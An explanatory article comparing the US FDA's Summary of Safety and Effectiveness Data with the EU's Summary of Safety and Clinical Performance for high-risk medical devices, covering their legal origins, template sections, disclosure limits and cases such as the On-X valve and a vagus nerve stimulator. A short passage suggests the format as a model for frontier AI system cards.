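# Public safety summaries for medical devices in the US and EU, and their use as a format for frontier AI

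## What the two summaries are and why they exist

The Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED) and the Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP) are public documents that summarize the evidence on high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves and breast implants. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues an SSED when it approves a device through its strictest form of review. In the EU, the manufacturer writes the SSCP, and an outside assessor called a notified body checks it. Both summaries exist because most of the underlying evidence stays confidential.

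Before a company can sell a new heart valve, it has to submit bench tests, animal studies, clinical data and manufacturing details. The assessor sees all of this, but the patient and the surgeon choosing between two valves do not. Medical journals publish only some of it. *The need for transparency of clinical evidence for medical devices in Europe* (Fraser, Butchart and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of 177 studies of new cardiovascular devices, of which only 49% had been published up to seven years after they finished. Anyone who wants the rest has to search for it. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers AI-based medical devices, researchers searched the literature, checked reference lists and company websites, and wrote to manufacturers, who had no duty to publish what they had given regulators.

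Fraser and colleagues describe a 51-year-old woman who received a mechanical heart valve called the On-X and took warfarin, a blood thinner, to prevent clots. Five months later a clot caused a stroke. A few days before the stroke, her INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was 1.9. That was within the reduced range of 1.5 to 2.0 that the manufacturer had announced was approved in Europe, and her doctors wanted to know what evidence supported the approval. Two heart surgeons reported the event to the British regulator, which asked the French regulator, which asked the French notified body that had certified the valve. The surgeons were told that the approval was appropriate and that the British regulator could not disclose any details.

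The doctors therefore had to guess what the European approval was based on. It was probably an American trial that had excluded patients with any tendency to clot, had given everyone daily aspirin alongside the warfarin, and had adjusted doses by home monitoring about every nine days. The advertising mentioned none of these conditions, and the woman's treatment had not followed them. When the FDA later approved the same lower range, it disclosed the details. Fraser and colleagues complain that nobody treating her could find out the basis for the European approval. They do not suggest that the approval caused her stroke.

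### Risk classes, premarket approval and CE marking

Both systems sort devices by risk and require more evidence for the riskier ones. The United States has three classes. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a report written for Congress, gives an elastic bandage as an example of class I, a stethoscope for class II and a silicone breast implant for class III. The EU has four classes. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)542* (2012), which accompanied its proposal for a new device law, puts sticking plasters in class I, dental filling material in class IIa, X-ray machines in class IIb, and heart valves and breast implants in class III. Breast implants are therefore in the highest class in both systems, but they reach the market by very different routes.

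In the United States, the company needs premarket approval (PMA) from the FDA, a government agency. The company submits its studies, and the FDA decides whether they give reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective for its stated use. Under the U.S. Congress' *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (1976), the agency must weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. It normally judges effectiveness from well-controlled investigations, but the act also lets it accept other valid scientific evidence.

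In the EU, the manufacturer of the implant contracts with a notified body, which audits the company's quality system, examines the design and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. No government agency approves the implant. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* (Hulstaert, Pouppez and colleagues, 2023) cites the Commission's own statement that the marking does not mean the EU or any other authority has approved a product as safe. Many people nonetheless take it for an official seal of safety.

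Notified bodies do a regulator's work, but they are often for-profit companies with the manufacturer as their client, an arrangement that is odd from an American point of view. Member states designate and monitor them, and there were about 80 in 2012. The current rules are stricter than the old ones. Before a member state can designate a notified body, a joint team reviews the application and helps plan and conduct an inspection of its premises. The team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. Fraser and colleagues point out that the EU's rules on public access to documents still do not cover notified bodies, so a doctor cannot use those rules to obtain a notified body's file.

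The two systems also require different evidence about a device, and the names of the summaries reflect this. An American company generally has to show that a novel high-risk device is *effective*, often with a randomised trial. A European company has to show that its device is safe, *performs* as intended and has an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. The EU has since added a requirement to show clinical benefit, but a manufacturer still does not have to compare its device with other treatments. In some cases it can rely on published data about a similar device, so an accurate SSCP may have no randomised trial of the device to summarise. Hulstaert and colleagues reviewed assessors' reports on 18 new implants and invasive devices whose makers wanted the Belgian public insurer to pay for them. Seven of the applications included a randomised trial of the device itself.

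### Section 520(h) and the American summary

Congress created the American summary in the same 1976 act that set up the three classes and premarket approval. The act added section 520(h) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It ordered the health secretary, for whom the FDA acts, to write regulations for releasing "a detailed summary of information respecting the safety and effectiveness of a device". The summary must come out when the agency issues its decision and must include any adverse effects on health. As written, the law covers refusals and withdrawals of approval as well as approvals, but the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template*, the form its reviewers fill in, mentions publication only on approval.

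The agency publishes a summary rather than the file because of the law's wording on trade secrets, now in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Section 520(c) forbids the agency to disclose a company's confidential commercial information except in accordance with section 520(h), and section 520(h) makes whatever the agency releases subject to section 520(c). The cross-reference is circular, but in practice the agency must publish a detailed account of the evidence and still protect the company's trade secrets.

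Congress also worried that a company could use the published summary of a competitor's expensive trial to support its own product. The 1976 act therefore barred this use, while still making the summaries public. Congress later loosened the rule, so that six years after approving a device, the FDA may use the safety and effectiveness data in that device's application when it considers another company's device. It still may not use the manufacturing methods or other trade secrets in the application.

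### Europe before and after the breast implant scandal

Europe had nothing comparable for another four decades. Two directives from the 1990s governed medical devices and bound everyone involved to confidentiality. One provision on clinical evaluation required that "all the data must remain confidential". The same directives required companies to run their trials in line with the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code of medical research ethics, under which researchers must make their results public. Fraser and colleagues call the provisions contradictory. In practice, confidentiality prevailed, and Europe disclosed no details of how anyone had reviewed the clinical evidence on a device. Researchers tracing how vaginal mesh implants had been approved on the basis of earlier ones had to use data from the FDA's website.

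In 2012 the Commission listed lack of transparency among the system's main shortcomings. In a Q&A that EUbusiness reprinted, it acknowledged that patients and health professionals had no access to essential information on how devices had been assessed or what clinical evidence supported them.

By then there had been a scandal over breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For several years, PIP had apparently filled its silicone implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its notified body had approved. French inspectors visited its factory from 16 to 18 March 2010. On 29 March, the head of the French health products agency suspended the sale, export and use of the implants, according to ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). Medical Xpress (2012) reported that more than 400,000 women around the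 world were thought to have received PIP implants. Trouble with certain metal-on-metal hip replacements added to the pressure.

The Commission opened a public consultation on new device rules in May 2008, almost two years before the inspection of PIP, where accounts of the reform often start. Most respondents, particularly member states and industry, thought a revision premature. The scandal then made delay hard to defend. The European Parliament passed a resolution on the implants in June 2012, and the Commission published its proposal that September. The new duties it proposed included a public summary for high-risk devices. The EU adopted the law in April 2017 as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and it took effect in May 2021.

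PIP is also a weak argument for a summary. The company deceived its notified body about what was in the implants. An SSCP draws entirely on the manufacturer's technical documentation, the confidential file on the device, so a PIP summary would presumably have described medical-grade silicone. A notified body comparing the summary with the file would have found that they matched. Unannounced factory inspections and laboratory tests, which the MDR also strengthened, protect against fraud much better than a summary does. The On-X valve is a better argument for a summary. The evidence probably existed and was probably sound for the patients in the trial, but doctors didn't have a page describing those patients.

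Article 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to draw up an SSCP for any implantable or class III device, unless the device is custom-made or still under investigation. The text has to be clear to the intended user and, where relevant, to the patient. A notified body validates the summary by checking it against the file, and uploads it to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. The preamble to the law gives several reasons for this openness, including informed decisions by patients and professionals and public confidence in the regulatory system. According to the preamble, the summary should also explain how the device compares with the alternatives.

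Fraser and colleagues wanted the law to go beyond summaries and guarantee access to all the clinical evidence that notified bodies and regulators review, except for justified technical secrets and protected manufacturing details. They saw no reason why doctors should know less about a device than about a new drug, and no evidence that the FDA's openness had held back innovation. A February 2018 ruling by the EU's General Court on access to drug data supported their position, at least by analogy. The court held that the public assessment report on a medicine could not by itself satisfy the EU's transparency rules. In November of that year, after an international investigation by journalists into faulty implants, senior doctors and consumer groups asked the Commission to make manufacturers publish all their safety evidence, according to ICIJ's *Doctors demand to see medical device safety evidence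 in Europe* (2018).

The MDR did not go that far, and the data that companies submit for CE marking remain confidential. Not every high-risk device on sale has an SSCP yet. Companies submit the draft when they apply for assessment under the MDR, and many older devices can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, according to the European Commission's recent proposal to revise the law.

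### The two documents side by side

The fullest guide to the European summary is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), which is non-binding advice from a committee of member-state representatives. The following comparison is based on that guide and the FDA's template.

| | SSED (United States) | SSCP (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The FDA, often working from a company's draft | The manufacturer |
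| Checker | The FDA itself | A notified body |
| Devices covered | Devices that go through premarket approval, and some major later changes, such as a new use | Class III devices and implantable devices of any class, except custom-made and investigational ones |
| Readers | The public, with no separate part for patients | Health professionals, with a separate part for patients where relevant |
| When published | When the FDA issues its approval order | When the notified body uploads the device's certificate, for most high-risk devices |
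| Updated? | Not routinely; a major change gets its own SSED | Yes: reviewed at least once a year for most devices, and revised if needed |

The two summaries differ more in coverage than they appear to. The European requirement applies to implants of every class, including products that are not high-risk, such as dental fillings.

The FDA tells its reviewers that the SSED is "an FDA document" and expects them to rework any draft they receive into the agency's own format. People often assume that it is a company document, like the SSCP, because it names the company on its first page and the company may well have supplied the first draft. Who is responsible for the text affects how much weight a reader can give it. When an SSED states that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, the agency that made the decision is explaining itself. In an SSCP, the same sentence is the manufacturer's claim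 about its own product, which the notified body has confirmed matches the file.

The format interests people who work on frontier AI because AI developers, like device manufacturers, hold most of the evidence about their own products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. Its developer usually runs most of the tests on it and keeps most of the results. Outsiders learn about them largely from the *system card*, the document in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some developers also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card is roughly equivalent to an SSCP that no notified body has had to validate. The European arrangement is easier to copy than the American one because it does not need a regulator with enough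 expert staff to write the summaries. Copying it would also mean letting developers choose and pay their own assessors, which is its most awkward feature.

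## Writing the American summary

An SSED usually starts from text written by the company. Every application for premarket approval must include a summary of about 10 to 15 pages. The FDA's guide for applicants, *PMA Application Contents*, lists what goes in it: the intended use, how the device works, the alternative treatments, the countries where it has been on sale, any withdrawals for safety reasons, and the results of the studies, "whether positive, negative or inconclusive". The company then argues that the evidence shows the device to be safe and effective, and discusses benefits and risks. The FDA warns against biased presentation and promotional claims. Companies have an incentive to comply, because a well-prepared summary makes the review easier and can serve as the basis for the SSED.

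This summary is required. FDA staff have 15 days to check that an application is complete, and under the FDA's *Acceptance and Filing Reviews for Premarket Approval Applications (PMAs)* (2019) they can turn away one that lacks a required item and doesn't explain why. The agency can also refuse to file an application that contains a false statement of material fact. The eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the FDA's regulations, defines such statements broadly enough to include silence or an omission that would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone. A company that left a failed trial out of its summary would be taking a legal risk even before any reviewer had worked on it.

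Many companies also draft the SSED itself, although the FDA tells applicants that they are "not responsible for completing or submitting this document". *Premarket Approval Applications (PMA) and Humanitarian Device Exemptions (HDE)* (Duggan, 2021), a set of training slides by a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the SSED an FDA document but adds "But company drafts". Duggan also tells companies that submit an application in instalments to send an SSED with each one. AdvaMed (2023), a trade association for device makers, lists the SSED first among the contents of an application, though it may be using the name loosely for the compulsory summary.

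There seems to be no official count of summaries drafted by companies, so their exact share is unknown. The slides and the FDA's standing instructions for handling company drafts both suggest that companies normally draft the summary.

Those instructions are in the FDA's template. If a reviewer has not put the company's draft into the agency's format, a separate group, the PMA Staff, sends it back. The headings are fixed. The reviewer keeps the template's black text, which is standard wording, and deletes the red text, which is advice. The agency's stated reason for this uniformity is to give companies a level playing field, which concerns industry more than readers. The instructions on drafts also deal mainly with format. Reviewers have to check the content against the evidence, but they don't have to rewrite the company's sentences, and it is hard to know how much of a typical draft remains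 in the final summary.

The template has no space for the names of the summary's writers. The formal sign-off is on the approval letter, which a division director or deputy usually signs, according to Psychiatric News' *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Device Approved With Multiple Cautions*. Staff interviewed for the Senate Finance Committee's *Review of the FDA's Approval Process for the Vagus Nerve Stimulation Therapy* (2006) said decisions on first-of-a-kind devices and new uses went one level higher, to an office director. The office director told the investigators that she typically read only the review team's internal memorandum before deciding. That memorandum, which the managers sign, records why the team recommends approval or refusal. The SSED is a separate document for the public.

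### The seventeen sections

| Sections | Contents |
|---|---|
| I–IV | The device and applicant, the approved use, when never to use the device, and a pointer to the label for warnings |
| V–VII | How the device works, alternative treatments, marketing history |
| VIII–IX | Potential adverse effects; laboratory and animal tests |
| X–XII | The main clinical study, the investigators' financial interests, other clinical data |
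| XIII–XIV | The advisory panel's votes and the FDA's response; conclusions on effectiveness, safety, and benefit and risk |
| XV–XVII | The decision, pointers to the label and approval order, references |

Much of the opening material is identifying information. The statement of approved use must match the label word for word. The list of potential adverse effects in section VIII is more informative because reviewers can look beyond the company's own trial to unpublished sources and experience with other devices of the same kind, whether or not the FDA approved those devices. Section IX gives the purpose, pass criteria and result of each laboratory and animal test.

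Section X, which covers the clinical study, is the longest part of the template. It gives the dates of treatment, the number of patients and hospitals, the type of control group, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and the statistical plan. It then lists who could join the trial, who could not, and what follow-up the patients received. The doctors treating the woman with the On-X valve could not get these details from Europe. The reviewer must also define success, both for a single patient and for the whole study. Without that definition, a reader cannot tell whether a good result is the one the trial set out to measure.

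The FDA requires the SSED to give the evidence "both positive and negative", and it bars any claim that the clinical results do not substantiate. The company's own summary must also include negative findings, but an FDA reviewer applies that rule to the SSED with the whole application at hand, including individual report forms for every patient who died during the trial or dropped out of it.

**Patient accountability.** The reviewer has to state how many patients enrolled and how many were available for analysis at the final visit, with a table or tree diagram accounting for the rest. The reviewer must also specify which patients belong to each analysis group. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps patients in the group to which the trial assigned them, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan. The choice can change the result. If 100 people receive an implant and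 20 with poor outcomes stop coming to appointments, a success rate based on the remaining 80 overstates how well the device works. Following the template, the reviewer also compares the trial's patients with Americans who have the disease, by sex, age, race and ethnicity. If the two groups differ substantially, the reviewer has to explain why the results still apply to everyone who might receive the device.

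**Adverse events.** For harms that occurred in the trial, the FDA wants the number and rate of each, in descending order of clinical importance, and suggests a column for the control group. Reviewers also have to describe device failures and any design changes that harms prompted during the trial. They may choose a cut-off, such as events that affected more than 1% or 5% of patients, apparently for the fuller discussion of events linked to the device or the procedure. In a trial of 200 people, a 5% cut-off could exclude a complication that nine of them had. The FDA warns reviewers about this problem in small studies of novel devices, because a low rate may matter a great deal once many more people receive the device. Reviewers also decide case by case whether a worsening of the original disease counts as an adverse event or as a lack of effect.

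**Financial interests.** Section XI states how many of the trial's investigators worked for the company and how many had other interests that they must disclose. These other interests are pay that could depend on the study's outcome, other significant payments, a proprietary interest in the product, and significant equity in the company. If any investigator has such an interest, the template calls for FDA statistical analyses of whether it affected the results. If the agency finds a problem, the summary must describe what it did next, such as auditing the data, asking for another study or excluding a hospital. The section gives only counts of investigators, so a reader can learn that three held equity but not who they were, how much they held or how many patients they treated.

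Section XII, on supplementary data, is optional. Reviewers may use it to report foreign studies, departures from the trial plan and investigators' possible biases. Reporting the last two should be compulsory, since they affect how far readers should trust section X.

The FDA can ask an advisory panel of outside experts to review an application at a public meeting. The FDA's *PMA Review Process* says the agency generally does this for the first device of a kind, and stops once it understands the issues such devices raise. Under the eCFR's *Procedures for review of a PMA*, a company can also insist on a panel unless its application largely repeats what a panel has already considered. The experts vote separately on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow their recommendation, but the SSED must give the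 vote tallies, and the agency must explain why if it rejects a recommendation.

In 2023, an FDA panel reviewed Symplicity Spyral, a catheter that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves near the kidneys. The panel voted 13–0 that the device was safe and 7–6 that it was effective. Medtronic (2023), the manufacturer, reported that members split 6–6, with one abstention, on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and that the chair broke the tie against the device. The FDA approved it that November anyway, as MedTech Dive noted. Without the template's rule, the agency could have published a favourable summary that omitted the panel's vote.

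Section XIV contains the FDA's conclusions about benefit and risk. Reviewers describe the benefits by type, size, probability and duration, and the harms by severity, type, rate and duration. They then discuss uncertainty, including the quality of the study and whether its results apply more widely, as well as the seriousness of the disease, the alternatives and patients' tolerance for risk. If the company supplied evidence of patients' own views, the reviewers list it. If not, they use a standard sentence to disclose that such views played no part in the decision or that the company supplied none.

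The section's final judgment is also standard text: the data support the conclusion that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Every approved device gets that sentence, so it adds no information beyond the fact of approval. The template has no equivalent sentence for a refusal. The passage on uncertainty is more useful because the reviewer has to write it for the particular device.

### What stays in the file

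The FDA asks reviewers to publish the pass mark for each laboratory test but to leave out trade secrets. Readers can still learn a fair amount. The SSED for Symplicity Spyral shows that the bond holding the catheter's tip must withstand a pull of 5 newtons (*P220026 · Medtronic, Inc. · QYI · Nov 17, 2023 · Cardiovascular*, a copy from the consultancy Innolitics). The result is given only as "Pass", so a competitor or hospital engineer cannot tell whether the bond broke at 6 newtons or at 60.

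Clinical results appear as totals and rates, so nobody can use an SSED to reanalyse a trial patient by patient. Access to the rest of the file depends on section 814.9 of the regulations, which the eCFR reproduces. Before a decision, the agency may not even reveal that an application exists unless someone has already made it public. Once it approves or refuses a device, the following rules apply:

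- **Open after the decision:** safety and effectiveness data that were already public, study protocols, reports of adverse reactions, complaints, and correspondence about the file. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details, and can withhold a protocol if the company shows that it is confidential.
- **Usually closed while the device is on sale:** safety and effectiveness data that nobody has published before. These become available if the company abandons the application, if a refusal or a withdrawal of approval survives all appeals, or if the FDA moves the device to a lower class. Even then, trade secrets stay out.
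- **Closed with narrow exceptions:** manufacturing methods, quality control procedures, formulas that give quantities, and sales figures that would reveal an individual company's business.

Under the second rule, the public can get more of the underlying data on a device that the FDA has refused than on one that surgeons implant every day. This is because data behind a product on sale are worth more to competitors, but patients also have more use for data on a device they can receive. For an approved device, the SSED is therefore often the most detailed account of the unpublished evidence that anyone outside the agency and the company will see.

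### Which changes get a summary

Companies keep changing devices after approval, and most changes do not produce an SSED. The FDA requires one for an original application and for a *panel-track supplement*, which is a request for a significant change in design or performance, or for a new use, that needs substantial new clinical data. Despite the name, a panel doesn't always review it. The FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) gives examples in which the product stayed the same. One company wanted to sell its aortic heart valve for use in the mitral position, where pressures and flow differ. Another wanted people to wear its contact lenses for up to 30 days instead of seven, which raised the risk of eye infections.

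If a modified device needs both new laboratory tests and new clinical data, the FDA generally treats it as a new device. The company then has to file a new application, which leads to a new SSED. This happened when a pacemaker manufacturer added a steroid to the tip of a lead.

Other changes go through quicker routes that fall outside the SSED rule:

| Route | Typical change |
|---|---|
| 180-day supplement | A new feature, or a design or software change |
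| Real-time supplement | A minor fix, such as one for battery failures, or a longer shelf life |
| Special supplement | A new warning or clearer instructions |
| 30-day notice | A change in the manufacturing process |
| Site change supplement | A different factory |

MedDeviceGuide's *PMA Supplement Types Explained* cites a Harvard analysis of pacemakers and similar electronic heart implants from 1979 to 2012, in which panel-track supplements made up 0.3% of all supplements. About 47% were 30-day notices, which concern manufacturing and would add little to a public summary of clinical evidence. Another 49% went through the 180-day and real-time routes, which cover changes to design and software. The mix may differ for other kinds of device. Because the FDA does not routinely update the SSED, a surgeon who looks up the one for a pacemaker approved long ago may be reading about a product that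 differs in many ways from the current version.

A reader of a panel-track summary may also need the original SSED, because the FDA lets reviewers refer to it instead of repeating the results of earlier laboratory tests that still apply.

### The FDA describing its own decision

The FDA writes the SSED after deciding to approve a device, so it has a reason to present the decision as sound. The best-documented example is a nerve stimulator that surgeons implant in the chest. Its maker, Cyberonics, already sold it for epilepsy and applied in 2003 to sell it for depression that other treatments had not helped.

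The only randomised comparison lasted 12 weeks. Depression symptoms fell by at least half in 15% of patients with the device switched on and in 10% of those with it switched off, a difference that could easily have been chance. More than 20 FDA scientists, medical officers and managers reviewed the application over about 15 months and concluded that it did not justify approval. The director of the FDA's device centre overruled them in July 2005. He found longer-term data from the company's studies compelling, but conceded in an internal memorandum that the short trial "failed to reach, or even come close to reaching, statistical significance" on its main measure.

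The Senate Finance Committee's investigators found neither that sentence nor the reviewers' opposition in the SSED. According to the published text, the centre agreed with its advisory panel, which favoured approval with conditions, and believed the company had provided reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. But the agency had first responded to the panel's vote by writing to the company that the application was not approvable. Before he made the decision, the director acknowledged to the investigators that the public would not know he had overruled his staff.

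The FDA defended the omission, writing to the senators that its policy is not to publish internal deliberations. It said that staff need to speak frankly and that the public might be confused by arguments that did not form the basis of the decision. The committee's staff replied that the agency had publicised internal disagreements in other cases when it suited management. They complained that doctors had no way to learn how contested the evidence was, but did not judge whether the device worked.

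This was an extreme case. FDA managers could remember only one other device in the previous decade on which the centre's director had made the final decision, and that time he had not overruled the office below him. The omission still shows a gap in the template's rules. Reviewers must explain a decision that departs from the outside panel's advice, but here the panel supported approval and the agency's own experts opposed it. Under the current template, reviewers are to describe "as appropriate" how issues raised by the panel or the FDA were resolved, which would allow an account of such a dispute but not require one.

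In the agency's defense, it has to answer for what it publishes. Federal rules required the director to put his reasons for overruling the team in writing, so there was a record to find. Senators could demand the internal documents, interview 11 employees and ask why the public text was incomplete. Within about two weeks of one of their letters, the FDA had added the disappointing 12-week result to its web page for patients. Anyone with an interest in an approval can also ask the agency to review it. A manufacturer writing the summary would have had at least as strong a motive to leave out the reviewers' objections, because its sales would have been at stake as well as its reputation.

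That accountability worked only because someone had brought allegations about the review to the committee. Nothing in the SSED would have alerted a reader. A summary written by the agency therefore looks more reliable on trial results, which the template specifies in detail, than on how confident the agency's experts were in them. The FDA could fix much of this by printing the review team's final recommendation in section XIII, next to the panel's vote. Its concern about protecting frank discussion is a fair argument against releasing every email and draft opinion, but a weaker one against releasing a formal recommendation that several managers have already signed.

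## Writing the European summary

The law gives a European manufacturer little direction on how to write its SSCP. Article 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) lists eight subjects that the summary must cover. Most of the drafting rules come from MDCG 2019-9 Rev.1, a 24-page guide by the Medical Device Coordination Group.

The group's guide uses "shall" for legal requirements, where the MDR has a matching "shall", and "should" or "recommended" for the group's own interpretation. The guide is not binding, so a company can depart from a "should", but it would presumably have to convince its notified body that the summary was still adequate. Several of the rules that matter most to readers, including those on disclosing equivalence and corrective actions, are only advice.

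The group advises the company's writers to take everything from the technical documentation, which includes test reports, the risk management file, reports on data gathered after sale and the clinical evaluation report. They may also use material from the instructions for use, which draw on the same sources. A critical study by outside researchers therefore appears in the summary only if the company has already included it in the technical documentation.

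Writers may add optional material from the file to help readers follow the rest, as long as the text stays readable and contains nothing promotional. Read literally, the ban on promotion covers only this optional material. But the group also says the whole summary "shall" be objective and cover both favourable and unfavourable data, a rule it takes from the MDR's requirements for clinical evaluation. Hulstaert and colleagues point out that misleading information can also lead to legal action.

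The group's template has nine sections. Article 32 lists risks last, but the template lists them fourth. The Commission can prescribe a form for the summary, but this template is only a recommendation.

| Section | Required by Article 32 | Added by the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Device and manufacturer, with their EU registration codes | All trade names, risk class, year of the first CE certificate, name of the notified body |
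| 2. Intended purpose | Purpose, indications, contraindications, target populations | Stage or severity of the disease, part of the body |
| 3. Description | The device, earlier versions and how they differ, accessories, products used with it | Materials that touch the patient's tissues, sterilisation, reasons for changes |
| 4. Risks | Residual risks, undesirable effects, warnings, precautions | A rate, period and source for risks; corrective actions |
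| 5. Clinical evaluation | A summary of the clinical evaluation and of follow-up after sale | Details of each study, a statement on equivalence |
| 6. Alternatives | Possible diagnostic or therapeutic alternatives | How their benefits and risks compare |
| 7. Users | Suggested profile and training | Any mandatory training before use, and later refresher training |
| 8. Standards | Harmonised standards and common specifications (technical requirements set by the Commission) | The year of each, and whether the company applied all of it |
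| 9. Revision history | Nothing | Date and main changes of each version, and the language the notified body checked |

### Describing the device and its earlier versions

The Basic UDI-DI, one of the codes in section 1, identifies a family of related models rather than a single product. All the models in a family share one SSCP, so the description in section 3 has to cover every one of them. The group suggests giving model numbers, sizes, and any software versions that could affect safety or performance. Without these details, a surgeon cannot tell whether the clinical results come from the model they have.

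Section 3 also covers what the device is made of. The group recommends naming materials that could cause an allergic reaction and substances that could cause cancer or harm fertility. For an implant that dissolves, the company should state how long the implant keeps its strength and how long the body takes to absorb it.

The company must refer to earlier generations of the device and describe the differences. The group adds that the company should highlight the reason for each change, such as reducing a known clinical risk or making production easier. If a company thickened the insulation on a pacemaker lead because the old insulation wore through, a doctor whose patients still have the old lead would want to know about both the change and the reason. The rule relies on the company to report its own motives, so a company could cite manufacturing reasons for a change it made to reduce a clinical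 risk.

### Putting numbers on the risks

A *residual risk* is one that remains after the manufacturer has done what it can to control it. The MDR requires the instructions for use to give information on any residual risks and undesirable side effects, and the group recommends that the SSCP include at least the same risks and side effects.

The summary also has to quantify the risks. Article 32 does not mention rates, but the MDR defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Medical Device Coordination Group reasons that information about a risk must therefore include its probability. It uses "shall" for this requirement, while the rest of what it says about rates is advice.

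The first of these is to give every rate with a period of use. A 2% failure rate for an implant means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one year or ten. The group suggests a fixed period, such as five or ten years from implantation, or events per 100 patient-years if the hazard is constant. That condition matters because a company can collect 1,000 patient-years by following 1,000 people for one year or 100 people for ten, but only the longer study would detect a part that wears out in year eight.

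The company should also make clear where each rate comes from. It may have followed patients in a planned study of the device, or taken an expected frequency from a review of the literature. If it relied partly on incidents that doctors and patients chose to report, it should disclose this and take "significant under-reporting" into account.

The following entry for a knee implant is invented. A vague version would be:

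> Loosening may occur in rare cases.

A version that follows the guide would be:

> Within five years of implantation, 12 of 400 patients (3.0%) needed another operation because the implant had loosened. These figures come from the manufacturer's planned follow-up study of this implant, in which 360 patients (90%) completed five years of follow-up.

The choice of source can greatly change the result. Suppose the same company had sold 20,000 of these implants over five years and received 60 reports of loosening. Dividing reports by sales gives a rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the rate in the study. But surgeons do not report every case, and many of the implants sold would have been in use for much less than five years. If the company used this figure, it would need to add that it came from spontaneous reports and that the true rate was probably higher.

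The guide does not rank the sources. If a company had both figures, publishing only the lower one would be hard to reconcile with its duty to include unfavourable data, but no specific rule requires it to present the study first.

Warnings and precautions come after the risks in the summary. The group allows general wording for those that concern only installation or special steps in a procedure, if the summary links to the full instructions. The summary should always include warnings about interference with medical examinations.

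The last part of section 4 covers corrective actions, which are steps, such as a recall, that a manufacturer takes to deal with a safety problem in devices already on the market. The manufacturer should give the date and circumstances of each action and describe what it did. An SSED cannot include later recalls because it dates from the approval.

### Summarising the clinical evidence

Section 5 must cover all the available clinical data on the device, "whether favourable, unfavourable, and/or inconclusive". The group recommends a separate summary of each clinical investigation done before CE marking, and lists 13 items to report in each one. These include the aims, the main outcome measures, who could and could not take part, the number of patients, the results, the share of patients who completed follow-up, and any devices that failed or needed replacing. The company should also state the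 study's limitations, such as losing touch with many patients, and name the country if the study took place outside the EU.

The list resembles the FDA's template, with one notable omission: it has no item for the investigators' financial interests.

The summary should then cover other data on the device, including published articles, patient registries and studies done after it went on sale. The company should disclose known problems with the data, such as a registry that lost track of some patients.

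The group recommends that companies report in the SSCP the outcome measure and success rate behind every clinical claim they make in their instructions, marketing or promotional material. To follow this advice, a company that advertised a lower dose of blood thinner for its valve would have to show in the SSCP what happened to patients on that dose. This could be one of the most useful recommendations in the guide, because it lets a doctor who sees an advertisement look up the evidence for its claims.

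The summary must also include a section on planned or ongoing follow-up studies. The group recommends describing any unanswered questions about the device, how the company will investigate them, and any new complications or unexpected failures.

**Equivalence.** If the notified body accepted clinical data from another device in place of data on this one, the SSCP should disclose that. It should name the other device and its manufacturer, and state whether that device has its own SSCP in Eudamed. If it doesn't, the company should summarise the other device's data and label them as such. The SSCP should also show whether those data came from clinical investigations of the other device or from somewhere else, because the other device may itself have relied on data from a third, as happened with vaginal mesh.

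Disclosure of equivalence may soon matter more. A company that wants to rely on data from another manufacturer's class III or implantable device currently needs a contract giving it continuing access to that device's technical documentation. The Commission has proposed dropping the contract requirement and accepting devices as equivalent if their clinical and biological characteristics are "similar" rather than the same. BioMed Alliance, a group of 34 European medical societies, opposes the change in *Medical societies’ position on the MDR/IVDR Revision Proposal* (2026). It cites heart valves, metal-on-metal hips and vaginal meshes that harmed patients after notified bodies had accepted equivalence despite a difference in design or manufacture. If the change goes through, more summaries will rely on data from other manufacturers' devices, and there would be a good case for making disclosure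 a legal duty.

### Comparing the alternatives

Article 32 requires the summary to cover possible alternatives but does not specify how. The group recommends comparing the device's benefits and risks with those of the alternatives, and describing the conditions in which a doctor might consider each. A company that appeals to the "state of the art" should support the statement, for example with guidelines from a medical society.

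This section is awkward for a manufacturer to write because the company has to describe its competitors' products fairly. It may also have little direct evidence to use. European law does not require a trial against other treatments, so the company may have to compare results from separate studies whose patients differed in age or severity of illness. A lower complication rate in its own study could mean only that its patients were healthier.

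In the sections on training and standards, the company must describe the experience or education that users need and list the standards it applied. If a standard changes, the company can wait until the next version of the summary to list the new edition.

### The part for patients

Every SSCP has a part for health professionals. The MDR requires the summary to be clear to patients "if relevant", and the Medical Device Coordination Group has interpreted this to mean that the SSCPs for some devices should have a separate part for patients. These devices are implants that come with an implant card (a record of the device for the patient to keep) and class III devices that patients use themselves. Products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic dermal fillers, should also have a patient part if they need an SSCP. For other devices, the company may decide whether to include one.

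According to *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*, dental implants need an implant card, while fillings and crowns are exempt. The maker of a filling must still write a summary for dentists, but can choose whether to write one for patients. Friedrich (2025), who runs a medical writing company that prepares SSCPs, reports in *Writing in plain language for the Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance* that many manufacturers write the patient part even when it is optional.

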